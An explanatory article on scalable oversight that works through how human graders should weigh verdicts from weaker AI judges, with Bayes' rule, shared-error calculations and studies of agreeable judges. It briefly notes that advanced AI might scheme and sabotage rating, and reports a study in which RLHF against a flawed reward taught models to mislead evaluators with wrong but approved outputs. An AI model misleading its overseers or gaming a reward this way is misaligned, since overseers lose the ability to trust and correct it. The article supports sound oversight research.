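# How human graders rely on weaker AI judges when checking AI outputs

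## Graders, AI judges and what "weaker" means

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, pay people to check the models' outputs. A grader reads an output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code, and decides whether it is correct or good. Often the grader also sees the verdict of an AI judge, a second AI system that has assessed the same output. The judge may be less capable than the system that wrote the output, or less accurate than the grader. How graders should use these verdicts is a problem in scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways people or weaker systems can supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided.

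### Why people grade AI outputs, and why it gets harder

The best-known use of grades is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), graders score or compare a model's responses. Developers then train a reward model to predict the graders' preferences, and adjust the original model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. RLHF is appealing, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), because judging a response is somewhat easier, faster and cheaper than writing a good one. But training also passes grading errors into the model. For example, if tired graders assume that longer responses are better, training will reward length.

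Developers also use grades to compute benchmark scores, which they use to compare models, so a grading error distorts those scores. Finally, graders spot-check systems already in use by reading a sample of conversations or agent actions for harmful behaviour.

Checking AI outputs becomes harder as the systems improve, partly because there is more to read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot read code as fast as its model Claude writes it. The outputs are also harder to understand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to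 confirm that one of these contracts does what the client wanted.

Definitions of scalable oversight reflect both difficulties, the volume of AI output and the skill needed to judge it. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues prefer to call the problem of skill "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also refer to the number of items. Bodkin and colleagues think volume may overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand.

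AI judges are an obvious response because they read quickly and do not tire. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of model behaviour, used Claude Opus 4.5 to score responses from 1 to 5, and recruited 50 people to rate some of the same scenarios to check the judge.

A developer may use a weaker judge because running the most capable model over every output is expensive, or because the most capable model is the one being examined. Jain and colleagues add that advanced systems might become able to scheme and sabotage the rating process, so developers should not fully trust ratings from such systems without better ways to monitor them. Partly for this reason, they expect people to remain part of the process even where AI raters become more accurate.

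### Three senses of "weaker"

Researchers use "weaker" loosely. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), the weaker party is whichever system supervises a stronger one. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the "weak supervisor" is a human non-expert who asks a model for software and cannot review the code. When "weaker" describes an AI judge, it can mean three different things, and advice that suits one meaning can do harm under another.

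A judge may be weaker in the sense that it is **less capable than the system it judges**. Suppose a new model writes a patch for a hospital's booking software, an older, smaller model approves it, and the grader is a junior programmer. She has good reason to be cautious about the approval, because the patch may contain a fault too subtle for the smaller model to detect. But she may be less able than either model, so she shouldn't assume her own reading is better than the judge's. Lower capability also doesn't always mean lower accuracy, because checking can be easier than writing. A small model that runs the hospital's test suite may catch errors that a much better programmer would overlook.

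An AI judge can be weaker in the sense that it is **less accurate than the grader overall**. Suppose a pharmacist grades 100 chatbot answers about drug interactions as correct or incorrect. She is right about 92 of them and the AI judge is right about 75. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so her lead of 17 items means she is right in most of the disagreements. If she knows nothing more about a disputed item, she should keep her own answer. A judge can be weaker in this sense even if it is more capable than the chatbot.

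**Less accurate than the grader on some items, though better overall.** A bilingual editor grades 1,000 machine translations as acceptable or not. The AI judge gets 920 right and the editor gets 850. But on the 100 translations that contain regional idioms, the judge gets only 50 right and the editor gets 80. If she followed the pharmacist's rule and kept her own answers, she would still get 850 right. If she adopted all the judge's verdicts, she would get 920 right but lose the benefit of her knowledge of idioms. If she grades the idiomatic translations herself and accepts the judge's verdicts on the other 900, she gets 950 right.

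Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker of this kind. It was more accurate than a typical human rater across all items, but less accurate than the rater on items where its own confidence was low. If an employer sends the editor only the idiomatic translations, the judge is less accurate than she is on the work she receives, although neither of them has changed. A judge's average accuracy can therefore mislead a grader who sees only a selection of items.

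### Four outcomes, and what the grader sees of them

There are four possibilities for a single item with a yes-or-no verdict. The right-hand column continues the invented example of the editor, before she has seen any of the judge's verdicts.

| Outcome | What the grader sees | Editor's 1,000 translations |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Agreement | 800 |
| Both wrong | Agreement | 30 |
| Only the grader right | Disagreement | 50 |
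| Only the judge right | Disagreement | 120 |

Filling in that column requires a gold label for each item, which is the answer researchers treat as true when they score graders and judges. An editor at work has no gold labels. When she compares her answers with the judge's, she finds 830 agreements and 170 disagreements, but she can't tell which 30 of the agreements are shared mistakes. How much an agreement should reassure her depends on how accurate she and the judge each are and how often both are wrong on the same item. On a finer scale, such as a score from 1 to 5, a disagreement no longer means that one of them is right, because they can give different scores and both be wrong.

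In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of disagreement. The "opportunity", Ω, is the share of items where only the human is right, so using the human answer would correct an AI error. The "risk", R, is the share where only the AI is right, so using the human answer would replace a correct one. They use these to derive the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers. If B is the share where both are right, the AI alone scores B + R, the human alone scores B + Ω, and a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either has it, scores B + R + Ω. The perfect chooser therefore beats the better of the two by the smaller of Ω and R. For the editor, that is 50 items, which makes the maximum score 970. Her simple division of labour by idiom reached 950.

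The table assumes that each item has a right answer, which is not true of some grading. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who must decide how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Human experts may disagree about that, in which case the gold label is one opinion among several.

### Reliance, deference and complementarity

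Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical studies, that one can occur without the other. For example, a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

Over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect AI output, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Under-reliance then means rejecting correct output. A table by Raees and Papangelis, which compares a person's first decision with the AI's advice and the final decision, shows a problem with these definitions. Someone who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong counts as over-reliant, even though the advice may have changed nothing. A newer approach, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, excludes such cases and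 considers only items where either the person's first answer or the advice, but not both, was correct.

For oversight, it is more useful to compare how well a grader does with the AI judge's help and without it. On this view, which follows Jain and colleagues, a grader over-relies on the judge if she does worse than she would unaided on items where it is wrong, and under-relies if she remains wrong on items where it is right.

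Suppose the editor now sees the judge's verdict before she decides. The judge is wrong about 80 translations. The editor was right about 50 of those unaided, but is right about only 35 when she sees the verdicts. She goes along with 45 wrong verdicts, but she would have misjudged 30 of those translations anyway, so her net loss from over-reliance is 15. On the 920 translations where the judge is right, her score rises from 800 to 880, and the 40 she still gets wrong are under-reliance. Her total rises from 850 to 915, and an employer who looked only at that total would not notice that she now corrects fewer of the judge's errors. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong. Raees and Papangelis similarly criticize studies that count only how often people agree with the AI, since the count does not show whether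 they agreed with correct advice or with mistakes.

A more basic objection to judging reliance by its results is that even the best available policy can lead a grader to accept wrong verdicts. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, her AI judge is right 90% of the time, and she cannot tell the judge's good verdicts from its bad ones. She does best by following every verdict, including the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar argument. It says that the standard notion of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis, and that researchers should separate how often a person follows advice from how well the person can tell one situation from another. The objection seems right, and it affects the choice of remedy, because a grader who follows too often needs a better rule, while one who cannot tell good verdicts from bad needs better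 information. "Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are still useful terms for what happened to accuracy, as long as nobody reads them as proof of carelessness.

Deference means adopting the AI judge's verdict without checking the reasons for it. It can be sensible, for instance when the editor accepts the judge's verdicts on plain sentences without idioms. A grader can also over-rely on the judge without deferring to it, by reading its argument carefully, finding it persuasive and abandoning a correct answer.

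Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The editor's 915 is well above her unaided 850 but below the 920 that the judge achieves without her, so the pair has not reached complementarity. Dividing the work does reach it, with 950. Shi and colleagues distinguish two ways to pursue complementarity. In assistance, the grader receives help from the AI and then decides. In hybridisation, the person and the AI each give an answer and a rule selects between them. One such rule, confidence-based routing, accepts the AI's verdict where the AI is confident and sends the other items to people.

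### Verdicts, critiques and evidence

An AI judge can offer several kinds of help, and its weakness matters more for some than for others. One kind is a verdict, which is a label or score such as "incorrect" or 2 out of 5. If the pharmacist sees only "incorrect", she has nothing to examine, so she can decide how much to trust it only from what she knows of the judge's record and any confidence level given with the verdict.

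A critique names a particular fault, for example that a chatbot's answer omits the lower dose for patients with kidney disease. A grader can check that claim directly, and may confirm it in a minute even if she had not thought of it herself. Similarly, if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines of a contract several thousand pages long, a lawyer has a manageable amount to check. A judge with a poor overall record may therefore still produce critiques worth reading. But a critique can be wrong, sometimes in ways that a grader finds hard to assess, and a weak judge's failure to find faults is little evidence that there are none.

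Evidence is material that the grader can assess without accepting the judge's conclusion, such as search results, a passage from the drug's official leaflet or the output of a software test. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for this kind of AI support, in which the system supplies information but withholds its own prediction. The AI still selects the evidence, so it isn't neutral. Jain and colleagues showed some raters word-for-word quotations from web pages and warned them that the quoted material might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

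In practice, a grader often gets a verdict followed by reasons and sources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who is given both the answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there.

Probability theory can largely determine how much weight the judge's verdict deserves, given what the grader knows about the judge, the item and her own accuracy. To find out how much weight graders actually give it, researchers have to observe them at work.

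## How far a weaker judge's verdict should move a grader

A grader marks a chatbot's answer to a tax question as correct, then sees that an AI judge has marked it incorrect. Her confidence should fall by an amount that depends on how much more often the judge rejects incorrect answers than correct ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines those two rates with her initial confidence to calculate how confident she should be now.

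### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A grader who is 80% sure of something has odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. When a verdict arrives, she multiplies:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this verdict if the claim is true ÷ probability of this verdict if the claim is false)

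The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises her confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a grader is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and the judge on 65%, and their errors are independent, so the judge is just as accurate on the items she gets wrong as on the others. When she is right, the judge agrees with her 65% of the time. When she is wrong, it agrees only if it is wrong too, which happens 35% of the time.

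- If the judge agrees, her odds become 4 × 0.65/0.35, or about 7.4 to 1. She should be 88% sure.
- If the judge disagrees, her odds become 4 × 0.35/0.65, or about 2.2 to 1. She should be 68% sure.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 items, she gets 800 right, and the judge agrees with her on 520 of those. It also agrees on 70 of the 200 she gets wrong. She is therefore right in 520 of 590 agreements and in 280 of 410 disagreements.

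She should keep her own answer in both cases, so seeing the verdicts doesn't change her score of 800. But she can still use them to choose which items to recheck. The 410 disagreements contain 130 of her 200 errors, so rechecking 41% of the items covers nearly two thirds of her mistakes.

But the 80% is an average, and a grader usually knows which items she finds harder. Suppose she is 98% sure of her answers on half the items and 62% sure on the rest, and her accuracy matches her confidence. If the judge is still right 65% of the time on the harder half, a contrary verdict there lowers her confidence from 62% to 47%, so she should switch. Doing so would give her 15 more correct answers per 1,000 items overall. A judge that is less accurate than she is overall can therefore change her decision, but only where its accuracy exceeds her confidence in her answer.

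### Judges that approve too much

The judge in this example is equally likely to err on correct and incorrect outputs, but many real AI judges approve far too many outputs. Suppose a judge approves 96% of correct outputs and 75% of incorrect ones, and the grader is 80% sure that an output is correct. If the judge approves it, the likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, and her confidence rises only to 84%. If the judge rejects it, the ratio is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, and her confidence falls to 39%, so she should now think the output is probably wrong.

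A grader can improve her score by deferring to a weaker judge when it rejects an output she has approved. Suppose both check 2,000 outputs, half of them correct. The grader grades 80% of each half correctly and scores 1,600. The judge approves nearly everything and scores 1,210, or about 60%. The grader approves 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct. The judge rejects 82 of those 1,000, and 50 of the 82 are incorrect. If the grader reverses her decision on all 82, she corrects 50 mistakes and makes 32 new ones, which raises her score to 1,618. The gain is small because the judge so rarely rejects anything. When the judge approves an output that she has rejected, she should ignore the approval, since the output still has only a 24% chance of being correct.

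The rates in the example are close to those in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study based largely at the National University of Singapore and run by a different team from the one that built the fact-checker. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and every model then judged all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the AI judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

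This weakness barely shows in overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. With that mix, a judge that is right on 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time overall. A program that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model in which a judge assesses some share of the items properly and guesses on the rest, with a fixed tendency to guess "correct". The rates of 96% and 75% fit a judge that assesses 21% of the items properly and approves 95% of the rest. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the Singapore project, calls this rubber-stamping. The term suits the judge's approvals, but its rejections are informative because it so rarely issues them.

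The table applies Bayes' rule to a grader who is 80% sure that an output is correct. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured the rates in the last two rows. The last row treats all 14 models as a single judge that rejects an output if at least four of them do.

| Judge | Approves correct outputs | Approves incorrect outputs | Grader's confidence after approval | Grader's confidence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
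| Errs equally both ways | 65% | 35% | 88% | 68% |
| Approves too much | 96% | 75% | 84% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 88% | 55% |
| Four-vote veto | 95.5% | 69.1% | 85% | 37% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid feedback than any other model, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, so its rejection should not reverse this grader's decision. A judge that catches more errors than another can still give a grader less reason to change her mind if it also rejects more valid feedback.

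How much a rejection should move the grader depends on the ratio between the judge's rejection rates for correct and incorrect outputs. Both rates are small, so a modest error in either can change the advice. The figures of 96% and 25% are roughly where most of the judges fell, not one judge's exact record. If a judge rejects 4% of correct outputs but only 10% of incorrect ones, its rejection leaves the grader 62% sure that the output is correct, and she should stand by her approval.

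Measuring the rates requires outputs that people know to be wrong, and good models produce few of them. Claude Opus 3's feedback contained only 40 invalid items out of 873. Labelling the feedback from five of the models took about 200 person-hours. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may vary with problem difficulty and error type, and they tested only one task. A grader who checks legal summaries can expect some judges to approve too much, but she shouldn't assume the Python figures apply to her task.

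The grader's starting confidence also matters. If the judge accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, a rejection should reverse her decision only if she was less than about 86% sure before seeing it. Someone who hadn't read the feedback and knew only that 92.5% of it was valid should still think a rejected item has a 66% chance of being valid. The grader's 80% must therefore already account for what she knows about how often such outputs are correct.

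### Adding up several evaluators

When several independent evaluators report, the grader can multiply in their likelihood ratios one after another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each evaluator a weight. For an evaluator who is right with probability p, whatever the true answer, the weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The grader adds the weights of everyone who says "correct", subtracts the weights of everyone who says "incorrect", and judges the output correct if the total is positive and incorrect if it is negative. If she has other information about how often outputs are correct, she also adds the log odds that an output is correct. An evaluator who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, one who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62, and one who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. An evaluator who is wrong more often than right has a negative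 weight, so the grader should lean towards the opposite of that evaluator's verdict.

With these weights, two AI judges that are each right 65% of the time cannot outvote a grader who is right 80% of the time, but three can. If all three verdicts contradict hers, the chance that she is right falls to 38%.

In his jury theorem of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them is more reliable than any one juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. Seven judges who are each right 65% of the time reach 80% by majority vote, which matches the grader. For equally reliable jurors, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin in votes, not the proportion. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a unanimous vote of ten is as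 strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, although many people would find the unanimous vote more convincing.

Condorcet's theorem implies that when jurors are usually wrong, adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. If a judge approves 75% of incorrect outputs, adding similar judges and taking a majority vote makes those outputs more likely to pass. In the Singapore study, a majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

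The remedy is to give approvals and rejections separate weights. For the judge with rates of 96% and 75%, an approval is worth +0.25 and a rejection −1.83, so one rejection cancels seven approvals. If 14 such judges err independently and 92.5% of the feedback they assess is valid, an item that three of them reject is probably invalid, even if the other 11 approve it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues found by experiment that a veto by four models worked best for estimating the share of valid feedback each model produced. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

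Even the veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, partly because the models' errors were not independent. If 14 independent judges each caught a quarter of the invalid items, about 2% of those items would get past all of them. If each caught 15%, about 10% would. In the study, more than a quarter got past every model. When evaluators share mistakes, adding their full weights exaggerates the evidence. This also applies to a grader and a judge who tend to fail on the same items.

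### What philosophers say about disagreement

Philosophers who debate how to respond to disagreement mostly discuss "epistemic peers", people who are equally good at judging a question. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should think you are no more likely to be right than your peer. His underlying rule is more general, and it doesn't tell you to move halfway towards everyone who disagrees with you. As Wilson reports it in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, when you learn that you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being the one who was right if the two of you disagreed.

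A grader who is right 80% of the time knows, before she looks at an item, that if she and the 65% judge disagree, she will be right in 280 cases out of 410. Under the rule, she should therefore be 68% sure of her own verdict when they disagree, as Bayes' rule also requires. If the judge were right 80% of the time too, she should be 50% sure.

In the version of Elga's rule that *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes, the probability also depends on whatever you have learned about how each party reached a view. Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster who does not know that you have been seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her forecast as it stands, but you can ask what she would predict if she knew. Similarly, if an AI judge saw only the chatbot's answer and the grader also has the taxpayer's file, the judge's usual accuracy overstates how much weight its verdict deserves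 on this item.

The rival extra weight view lets people favour their own opinion even over a peer's. Elga objects that it would let you conclude that you were better than your peer just by noting your disagreements and assuming the peer had made most of the mistakes. Graders can make the same mistake when they use their own answers to score an AI judge. The 80% grader agrees with the 65% judge on 590 items out of 1,000, so she would put its accuracy at 59%. A judge that was right 90% of the time would agree with her on only 74% of items, so she would wrongly conclude that it was less accurate than she is.

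Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts equal weight for measuring instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers show 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner has any reason to favour his own. But he rejects equal weight as a general rule for people who have reasoned about evidence. On his alternative, the Total Evidence View, what you should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and what each party thinks of it. If the grader has applied the tax rules correctly, the rules support her answer, and she may be entitled to more than 68% confidence. If she has misread them, she lacks that support, however sure she feels.

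Kelly seems right that the tax rules don't stop being evidence when somebody disagrees about them. But his view is hard to use as an instruction, because a grader who has misread the rules will usually believe she has read them correctly. If she has no time to look again, the two accuracy rates are a better guide than her impression of how well she reasoned. If she has time, Kelly's view is a good reason to reread the rules.

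Kelly's discussion also bears on graded scores. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident and the other slightly less, who each accept that the other is being reasonable. It seems wrong to him that either must change their confidence. A defender of the equal weight view can reply that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence, but Kelly considers that an extremely strong claim. If a grader gives an essay 4 out of 5 and a judge gives it 3, and both scores are defensible, the difference is weak evidence that either made a mistake.

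### Agreement as evidence

David Christensen, who like Elga thinks people should adjust their beliefs in response to their peers' opinions, noticed that doing so does not always mean moving towards the other person's number. Easwaran and colleagues discuss his example of a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Her confidence should rise, because the colleague checked the dose separately and reached the same result, but averaging the two figures would lower it to 96.5%.

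Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. If one person gives a claim probability p and another gives it q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For the doctors, this comes to 99.9%. In the paper, "synergy" refers to cases like this, where the result lies outside the range of the original opinions. The formula is a shortcut that matches Bayes' rule when the two people have independent evidence and each person's stated confidence fairly reflects their evidence.

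The choice between averaging confidences and multiplying odds matters even more when the judge is weaker than the grader. Suppose the grader is 80% sure that an answer is correct and the judge is 65% sure. Averaging would lower her confidence to 72.5%, even though the judge agrees with her. Multiplying the odds would raise it to 88%.

The formula needs adjusting for a judge that habitually reports high confidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about his team. They choose a "break-even point" for him, a level of reported confidence that should leave the listener's own confidence unchanged. Suppose an AI judge reports 90% confidence in almost every answer, and the grader sets the break-even point there. If the judge then reports 70% confidence that an answer is correct, this counts against the answer, and the grader's own confidence should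 drop from 80% to 51%.

A break-even point also keeps the grader from double counting what she and the judge both already knew. Suppose each gives a piece of feedback a 92.5% chance of being valid, only because 92.5% of such feedback is valid. Multiplying their odds would make her more than 99% sure that it is valid, although neither has examined it. With the break-even point at 92.5%, her estimate stays at 92.5%.

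### When the grader can check the reasons

A verdict is useful largely because it stands in for evidence the grader hasn't seen. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying your odds by another person's in effect adds their evidence to yours. If the grader already has the judge's evidence, giving the verdict full weight would count that evidence twice.

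Suppose the judge rejects the tax answer because the chatbot used last year's allowance, and the grader looks up the allowance. If the chatbot used the wrong one, the answer is wrong, whatever the judge's track record. If it used the right one, the judge's stated reason for rejecting the answer is false. Once the grader knows whether the reason is sound, the verdict is about equally likely whether the answer is correct or not, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. Philosophers say that the reason "screens off" the verdict from the truth.

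Invented figures for the 82 outputs that the grader approved and the judge rejected illustrate the effect. Of these, 50 were incorrect and 32 correct. Suppose the judge gives a reason for each rejection and the grader checks it. She confirms a real fault in 40 of the incorrect outputs and is misled into confirming a fault in 2 of the correct ones.

| Result of her check | Incorrect outputs | Correct outputs | Chance the output is correct |
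|---|---|---|---|
| She confirms the fault | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| She does not confirm it | 10 | 30 | 75% |

If the judge's reason for rejecting an output doesn't hold up, the grader's confidence in her approval should return to nearly the 80% she started with, and she should keep the approval. Reversing only the 42 approvals where she confirmed a fault gives her a net gain of 38 correct grades. If she had accepted all 82 of the judge's rejections without reading the reasons, the net gain would have been 18.

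The verdict still has some value after the check if the judge had grounds it did not state, or if the check could be wrong. Easwaran and colleagues discuss another of Christensen's examples, in which two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both have seen the bill, so neither has evidence the other lacks. Each should still take the other's answer seriously, because each could have made an arithmetic mistake independently of the other.

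Agreement counts for less when the evidence is open to interpretation. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two weather forecasters who study the same data and are each 55% confident of rain. Each thinks the data, properly read, support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and is 75% sure it is 60%. Learning that they agree should make them surer that they have read the data correctly, but it gives them no new weather data. Their confidence in rain should rise only to 58%, and it should not pass 60% even if a hundred more forecasters read the same data in the same way.

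## When agreement with a weaker judge points to the grader's own error

When a grader with 80% accuracy and a judge with 65% accuracy err independently, the judge's agreement raises the grader's confidence to 88%. If they tend to go wrong on the same items, agreement is weaker evidence that she is right, and with enough overlap it should leave her less confident than she was before seeing the verdict. A short calculation gives the amount of overlap required, though its figures are invented and it does not come from a published study.

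### How much overlap it takes

Suppose every verdict is simply right or wrong. Let h be the share of items the grader gets wrong, which is below one half. Let j be the share the judge gets wrong and b the share they both get wrong. Both are right on a share of 1 − h − j + b, where adding b corrects for subtracting the shared errors twice. When they agree, the chance that the grader is right is therefore

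(1 − h − j + b) / (1 − h − j + 2b)

Before she saw the verdict, her chance of being right was 1 − h. Agreement lowers it if the fraction is smaller than 1 − h, which rearranges to

b > h(1 − h − j) / (1 − 2h)

The shared errors cannot outnumber the grader's own, so b is at most h. Setting b equal to h reduces the condition to j > h. Agreement can therefore be evidence that the grader is wrong only if the judge is less accurate than she is.

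For the 80% grader and the 65% judge, h is 0.20, j is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.15. The table shows results for 1,000 items at different levels of overlap.

| Items both get wrong | Agreements | Grader right when they agree | Disagreements | Grader right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (independent errors) | 590 | 88% | 410 | 68% |
| 150 (the threshold) | 750 | 80% | 250 | 80% |
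| 180 | 810 | 78% | 190 | 89% |
| 200 (all of her errors) | 850 | 76% | 150 | 100% |

When a grader and a weaker judge share enough of their errors, the judge's verdict gives no evidence about whether the grader is right. Beyond that threshold, she is more likely to be right when the judge disagrees with her than when it agrees. Suppose both rely on the same out-of-date tax guide and make the same errors where it is out of date, but the judge also misreads foreign income and makes arithmetic mistakes. Their disagreements nearly always come from the judge's extra mistakes, so the grader is probably right in those cases. If they agree, the judge has avoided its extra mistakes on that item, but both may have followed the guide into the same error.

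Overlap also changes which items she should recheck. With 180 shared errors, the 190 disagreements contain only 20 of her 200 mistakes, while 190 items picked at random would contain about 38.

But she should not change an answer because the judge agrees with it. When they agree, her answer is more likely to be wrong than right only if h + j is greater than 1, so this judge would have to be wrong more than 80% of the time.

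The closer the judge's accuracy is to the grader's, the more of her errors it must share before its agreement is evidence that she is wrong. A judge that is right 75% of the time must share more than 92% of her errors, one that is right 65% of the time must share more than 75%, and one that is right 55% of the time must share more than 58%.

Anyone with gold labels can run an equivalent test by adding the judge's error rate on the items the grader got wrong to its error rate on the items she got right. If the sum is more than 100%, agreement with the judge is evidence that she is wrong. At the threshold in the table, the two rates are 75% and 25%. Unlike the formula, this test also works for graders who are wrong more than half the time.

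### Items on which the judge usually fails

Even when a grader and a weaker judge share no blind spot, their agreement can be evidence that the grader is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens whenever the judge is wrong on more than half of the items, because the judge's verdict then has a negative weight.

A judge that is accurate overall can be wrong on most of the items that reach a grader. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, and the company sends the grader only the verdicts that customers dispute. Customers dispute 90 of the 100 wrong verdicts and 60 of the 900 right ones, so the judge is wrong on 60% of the grader's queue. If the grader is right on 80% of the queue and her errors are independent of the judge's, her confidence should fall from 80% to 73% when the judge agrees with her and rise to 86% when it disagrees. Benchmark designers create a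 similar queue when they keep only the questions that models fail.

Selecting items because they are hard usually has a milder effect. On yes-or-no questions, it tends to bring the judge's accuracy closer to 50%, where its agreement is no evidence that the grader is right. Agreement becomes misleading only when the selection picks out the judge's failures in particular, as the customers' complaints do.

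### Outputs trained to win approval

Training can also make a model's errors more likely to escape both the grader and the judge. If a developer rewards a model for outputs that an automatic judge approves, the model learns to avoid only the mistakes the judge can detect. If the judge has the same weaknesses as people, the remaining mistakes will tend to get past people too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with programs and with answers to questions about long passages. For the programming task, they first watched human evaluators check code and found that the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, they used an automatic reward that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The reward's verdicts correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, close to the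 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The human verdicts correlated less strongly with true correctness, at 0.49.

After the model was trained, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of incorrect programs that people approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they also tended to be harder to read. On the passage questions, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. A model trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

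The evaluators in this study never saw the automatic verdicts. If they had, a pass would have become weaker evidence that a program was correct as training went on, but it could never have been evidence that the program was incorrect. A correct program passes every test, including the two simplest. Once nearly all incorrect programs pass those two as well, the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1.

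The judge's approval can be a bad sign only if the judge also rejects some correct outputs, for example because their explanations are less confident and polished. Suppose a grader has approved 1,000 answers, 700 of them right. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, but training has made the wrong ones so polished that the judge approves 97% of them. The judge's approval should then lower the grader's confidence that an answer is right from 70% to 68%, while its rejection should raise it to 89%.

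The judge's approval is a bad sign here because, among the outputs the grader approved, the judge is more likely to approve an incorrect one than a correct one (a likelihood ratio below 1). Wen and colleagues found that people approved more errors, but they did not measure this ratio, so their study doesn't show that a judge's approval becomes a warning. They also used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Later studies give some reason to think that better models won't remove the problem, because more accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes as each other.

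### More than two possible answers

Agreement is stronger evidence that both answers are right when a question has many possible answers, because two wrong answers often differ, while on a yes-or-no question they always match. Suppose the grader, who is right 80% of the time, and the judge, which is right 65% of the time, answer 1,000 questions with four options each. If they err independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, both are wrong on 70 questions but give the same wrong answer on only about 23. The grader is then right in 520 of roughly 543 agreements, or 96%, compared with 88% for yes-or-no questions. With ten options, the grader is right in more than 98% of agreements.

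Real mistakes cluster on tempting wrong answers, which weakens the effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this clustering on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

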